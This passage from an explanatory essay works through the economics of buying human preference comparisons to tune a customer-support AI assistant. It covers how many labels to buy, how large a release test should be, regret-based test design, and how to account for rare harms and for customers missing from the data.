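The earlier examples took the company's budget as given. To choose a budget, the company has to know how much money it loses by using a worse assistant. Let V be that loss per unit of the suboptimality gap, over the whole time the company uses the model. If the assistant will handle a million conversations, and raising an answer's reward by 1 saves $0.20 on average, V is $200,000. A gap of 0.05 then costs $10,000, or one cent per conversation.

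Little research on preference data addresses how much of it to buy. Zhang and Duan (2024) note in *VickreyFeedback* that earlier work had neglected the economic value of preference datasets. They propose an auction among the AI models that supply the answers, which lowers the price of data but doesn't determine how much to buy.

### The best purchase

With c for the price of a comparison and a gap of √(d/n), the labels and the remaining gap together cost

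cn + V√(d/n).

One more comparison costs c and reduces the expected loss by V√d / (2n^(3/2)). The total is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

n = (V√d / 2c)^(2/3).

For d = 50, V√d is about 1.41 million. Dividing by 2c, with c = $0.67, gives about 1.06 million, and raising that to the power 2/3 gives about 10,400 comparisons.

| Parameters | Best purchase | Labelling cost | Remaining gap | Loss from the gap | Total |
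|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,400 | $6,900 | 0.069 | $13,900 | $20,800 |
| 500 | 22,300 | $15,000 | 0.150 | $29,900 | $44,900 |

With ten times as many parameters, the best purchase is only about 2.2 times as large (the cube root of ten). The company accepts a gap more than twice as large because narrowing it further would cost more than it saves. A fixed quality threshold would instead require ten times as many comparisons for 500 parameters as for 50. If the threshold is a gap of 0.05, the comparisons for 500 parameters cost $134,000 and the remaining gap causes a $10,000 loss, for a total more than three times the $44,900 in the table.

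The sum of the labelling cost and the remaining loss is lowest when the loss is twice the labelling cost. The company doesn't have to hit this point exactly, since buying half as many comparisons raises the total by only 11%, and twice as many by 14%.

### Faster and slower returns

If the gap is a/n for some constant a, the total is cn + Va/n, which is lowest at n = √(Va/c), where the labelling cost equals the remaining loss. For the regularised gap d/(βn) with β = 0.1 and 50 parameters, a is 500 and the company should buy 12,200 comparisons for about $8,200. With 500 parameters the formula gives 38,600 comparisons, but the fast rate begins only at 50,000, so the slow-rate answer of 22,300 is still the best.

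This calculation leaves out the labels needed for coverage. If the company cares only about true reward, the penalty can also cost it up to VβM, or $20,000 when the best policy is 1 nat away.

Large neural networks may follow the law that Aouad and colleagues found, in which the gain over the reference policy grows with √log n. If the gain is g√log n plus a constant, the company should stop buying when

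V · g / (2n√log n) = c.

For g = 0.2, that happens at about 9,800 comparisons. Doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 costs $3,350 and is worth about $4,700. Doubling again to 20,000 costs $6,700 and is worth about $4,500. Because each doubling brings nearly the same gain, the best number of comparisons to buy is almost proportional to V, whereas at the slow rate it grows only as V^(2/3).

The company has to estimate g from its pilot. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, g depends on how widely rewards vary and on how noisy the labels are relative to that variation. If the pilot gives g = 0.05, the company should stop buying at about 2,700 comparisons. A cap on the policy's divergence can also be a reason to stop early. With a cap of 8 nats, the gain would stop growing at about 3,000 comparisons, though this figure is rough because of the constants inside the logarithm.

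### When there is a real target

Sometimes a company has to meet a threshold, such as a level of quality required by a contract. For this case, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, define the total cost as the cost of the data plus a penalty for missing the threshold. In their example, a startup pays $1 per image and loses $1 million in profit if its object detector isn't accurate enough within five years.

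One method trains the model on growing subsets of the existing data and fits a curve to each of many random resamples of the results. Each curve gives a different estimate of how much data the model needs to reach a target performance. If a company can buy data only once, it should keep adding items to the order until the price of one more equals the penalty for missing the target times the chance that this item is the one that reaches it. It should buy nothing if every possible purchase costs more than it saves in expected penalty.

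Suppose the support company thinks it needs between 10,000 and 40,000 comparisons to reach its target, with every number in that range equally likely. It should buy all 40,000 if missing the target would cost more than $26,800, and none otherwise.

Extrapolating a single curve is risky because a small error can greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. If a target requires √log n to reach 3.5, where n is the number of comparisons, the company needs about 209,000. If the true requirement is 2% higher, at 3.57, it needs about 343,000. On image tasks, the method of Mahmood and colleagues was roughly half as likely to miss a target as extrapolating one curve.

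Performance may never reach the target, however much data is collected. Zhao, Liang and Zou (2022), in *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning*, therefore predict the performance ceiling separately from the amount of data needed to approach it, using pilots of as few as 50 examples. They used tabular data, so their method may not transfer to preferences. If performance is already close to the limit that noise allows, *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) recommends collecting new features instead of more examples. For the support assistant, that could mean adding the customer's order history to the reward model's input.

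### Simpler models, delay and not deploying

In the first table, the 500-parameter model costs the company $24,100 more than the 50-parameter model, counting both labels and the remaining gap. It is therefore worth choosing only if the simple model's inability to represent the true reward lowers reward by at least 0.12. For a company with a thousand times as much at stake, the threshold is only 0.012, so large developers have better reason to use complex models.

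Whether to start the project depends on the system the company already has. As *Buying Data Over Time* (2021) points out, the value of a data-driven method is relative to the performance of the method it replaces. If the existing system falls short of the best policy by s, buying comparisons pays only when Vs exceeds the lowest total cost, which means

V > 27cd / (4s³).

For s = 0.2, a model is worth building only if V exceeds about $28,000 with 50 parameters or $283,000 with 500. At V = $200,000, the company should tune the 50-parameter model but not the 500-parameter one. Complexity affects this decision far more than the size of the purchase, because a model with ten times as many parameters requires only 2.2 times as many labels but needs ten times as much use to be worth building.

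Once the company has paid for the labels, their cost should not affect whether it releases the model. If it had already bought 22,300 comparisons for the complex model, it would be right to release that model, because reducing the gap from the existing 0.2 to 0.15 would save $10,000.

Waiting for labels also delays the release of the better assistant. Suppose annotators supply 2,500 comparisons a week, the existing system falls short by 0.2, and the company will replace the new assistant a year from now regardless of when it is released. Each week of labelling then means one less week of using the new assistant, which lowers the best purchase for the simple model from 10,400 comparisons to about 8,400. A longer delay makes sense if early mistakes would do lasting damage, which V doesn't include.

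### How large a release test must be

These decisions rely on bounds, so before release the company should have people compare the new model's answers with the existing system's. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a win rate of p against 50%, it needs

m = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

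comparisons. For p = 55% this is about 780, which cost $523, and for p = 52% about 4,900, which cost $3,283. In rewards, these win rates correspond to advantages of 0.20 and 0.08.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a 90% chance of detection, which raises the number of comparisons needed to about 1,050 for a 55% win rate and 6,600 for 52%. A 65% win rate needs only 114 observations at the same error rates, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, used 800 samples and about 65 annotators for each human evaluation reported in *Command A* (2025). That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate but is far too few samples for 52%.

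Many real differences between models are small. Lee looked at pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers, and found that 17.6% had a win rate within 10 percentage points of 50%. On a similar site for code, the figure was 41%. Lee also proves that when the difference is spread across many kinds of prompt, dividing the votes in the prompts' natural proportions works nearly as well as the best possible division.

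Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the win rate before choosing the test size. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a test of 731 votes. But the standard error of a win rate based on 50 votes is 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 62%. The company would do better to size the test to detect the smallest difference that matters to it.

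The formulas also assume that the votes are independent. If several votes concern the same prompt, the company has to allow for their similarity. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that doing so could more than triple the standard error on two popular benchmarks, and a threefold increase would require nine times the data. Testing several candidate models also requires more votes. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for this with Holm's method, whose strictest step divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With five candidates, the test for a 55% win rate then needs about 1,170 votes instead of 780.

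### Choosing the better model without a significance test

A significance test protects the company from switching to a model that is no better than the old one. But if the two are equally good and switching is free, the company loses nothing by switching. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) therefore choose the test size that maximises total profit, then use whichever option did better, whether or not the difference is significant.

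"Test & Roll: Profit-Maximizing A/B Tests" gives the example of a website that expects 100,000 visitors and has two versions of a page. Past tests suggest that click rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The profit-maximising test shows each version to 2,284 visitors, while a conventional test needs 18,468 per version. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one. It still gets 476 more clicks overall, because fewer visitors see the worse page during the test. When it does pick the worse page, the two pages are usually nearly equal.

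The company can use the same reasoning, with the price of comparisons in place of lost clicks. Suppose it expects the difference in reward between the new and old models to be zero on average, with a standard deviation of τ = 0.1. After m comparisons the standard error of the difference is about 2/√m. If the company releases the model that looks better, its expected gain over choosing without a test is

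V · τ² / √(2π(τ² + 4/m)) − cm.

| Comparisons in the test | Cost | Chance of picking the worse model | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $134 | 30% | $4,500 |
| 780 | $523 | 20% | $6,000 |
| 1,250 | $838 | 16% | $6,100 |
| 4,900 | $3,283 | 9% | $4,400 |

The best test uses about 1,250 comparisons. Under these assumptions, the average difference between the models is 0.08, a win rate of 52%, so a conventional test would use 4,900 comparisons. Testing with 4,900 would gain the company no more than testing with 200.

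This approach depends on the assumed spread of differences. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, avoid that assumption by limiting the worst-case regret. Regret is the chance of choosing the worse option times how much worse it is. It is highest for differences of intermediate size, because choosing wrongly does little harm when the difference is small and is unlikely when the difference is large. They show that, for two treatments that each either succeed or fail, 145 patients per treatment keep the regret below one percentage point if doctors adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial. If doctors adopt the new treatment only when a 5% significance test favours it, the same limit requires 3,488 patients per treatment.

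For the company's comparisons, the worst-case regret is about 0.34/√m, so about 1,160 comparisons keep it below 0.01. The formula for the best purchase also applies, with 0.34 in place of √d, and gives a test of about 1,370 comparisons. This is close to the 1,250 above, even though it requires no assumption about how much the models differ.

Two reanalyses of medical trials reached similar conclusions. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients to compare removing lymph nodes with observing them. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies a regret of 0.0085. If a common side effect of surgery counts as a one-fifth loss of welfare, 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit. *Smaller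 clinical trials for decision making* found that cutting the sample in another trial made a significant result less likely but hardly changed the economic case for adopting the treatment.

A company may still have good reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing a model. Switching is rarely free, and if the rollout costs $10,000, the company should require an expected advantage of at least 0.05. Manski also accepts that it may be reasonable to place the burden of proof on a new treatment when the standard one is known to work well. A new model can have faults that a preference test won't reveal, whereas the company has already seen how its existing system fails.

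### Log-odds and money

All of these calculations convert reward into money at a constant rate, but comparisons measure reward in log-odds and don't provide that rate. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns similar reward differences to both pairs.

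Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons alone can't always identify the model a developer would prefer. Suppose model A is better on one prompt and model B on another. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. The theorem assumes that labels record only which answer is better. Repeated noisy choices would also show how consistently people prefer one answer, but not how much the difference matters.

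One proposal is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such amounts and reported that giving each amount took 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A variant of DPO then trains the policy to match the amounts.

In a small test where annotators could also judge the models as a whole, this variant chose the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. On ordinary held-out pairs, the two methods were almost equal, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When pairs were weighted by the stated payments, the variant scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%, but DPO did better on questions of style. In a simulation that used exact reward differences as labels, which people can't provide, the variant achieved more after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000.

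Willingness to pay would help the company decide which mistakes to fix first, but it doesn't determine V. The annotators never paid, and people may state amounts they wouldn't spend. The method also divides each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes annotators comparable but means the results are no longer in dollars. The company could instead find V by measuring how refunds and repeat calls change when it moves some customers to a model with a higher reward.

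A rough estimate of V is enough to choose the number of comparisons. If the true value is twice or half the company's estimate, the resulting purchase costs at most 6% more than the best one.

### Rare harms and outsiders

The average gap can be small even when rare mistakes are expensive. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gives advice that costs the company $5,000 in compensation. Over a million conversations, that comes to $500,000. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, those answers can add at most 0.0001 to the average gap, which is worth $20 under the formula.

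Even a release test of 4,900 comparisons has only a 39% chance of including one of these answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no failures. Asking annotators what they would pay doesn't help with answers they never see.

The company can include harms in the decision by separately estimating how often they occur and how much loss each one causes, then adding the product to the expected loss. Manski recommends the same for medical trials. Trials of the blood thinner warfarin have treated strokes as the main outcome and serious bleeding as secondary, although both matter to the patient. Manski would weight every combination of the two by its probability and its effect on welfare. The rate of a harm that hasn't happened yet is hard to estimate. The company can test for it with prompts written to provoke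 it, or pass risky topics such as medical questions to a person and release the assistant for everything else.

V also includes only the company's own losses. If wrong answers cost customers and others three times as much as they cost the company, the full V is $800,000 and the best number of comparisons to buy rises from 10,400 to 26,100. A release can also be profitable for the company but harmful overall, for example if the assistant saves money by discouraging valid refund claims. Buying more comparisons won't prevent this unless the people who lose money influence the labels or the law makes the company compensate them.

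A related problem is that some people may be missing from the data. Manski and Tetenov show that if a trial provides no information about a share κ of the population, the bound on regret grows by κ times the full range of outcomes, whatever the sample size. If the company's annotators and prompts leave out a tenth of its customers, the bound rises by 0.1, ten times the limit of 0.01 used above. Recruiting from the missing group would help more than enlarging the test.

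### Unknown constants

The figure of 10,400 comparisons also assumes that the constants in the bound equal one. Including the factor of 26 from the earlier bound for linear rewards makes the gap about five times as large for the same n and raises the best purchase to 30,700. If a company still bought 10,400, its total cost would be only 26% above the minimum.

The decision to start the project is much more sensitive. With the factor of 26, the lowest total for the simple model rises from $20,800 to $61,700. If the existing system falls short by 0.2, replacing it can save at most $40,000, so the increase turns a worthwhile project into one that loses money.

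General bounds tend to exaggerate such costs. In the example with two treatments, Manski and Tetenov's general bound requires 1,840 patients per treatment, while an exact calculation gives 145. The company should therefore not reject a project because of a bound alone. It can run the pilot, tune a model on the results, and spend $838 on 1,250 comparisons between that model and the existing system. The standard error of the measured advantage would be about 0.06, small enough to distinguish no improvement from the improvement of 0.13 predicted by the formula with constants of one.
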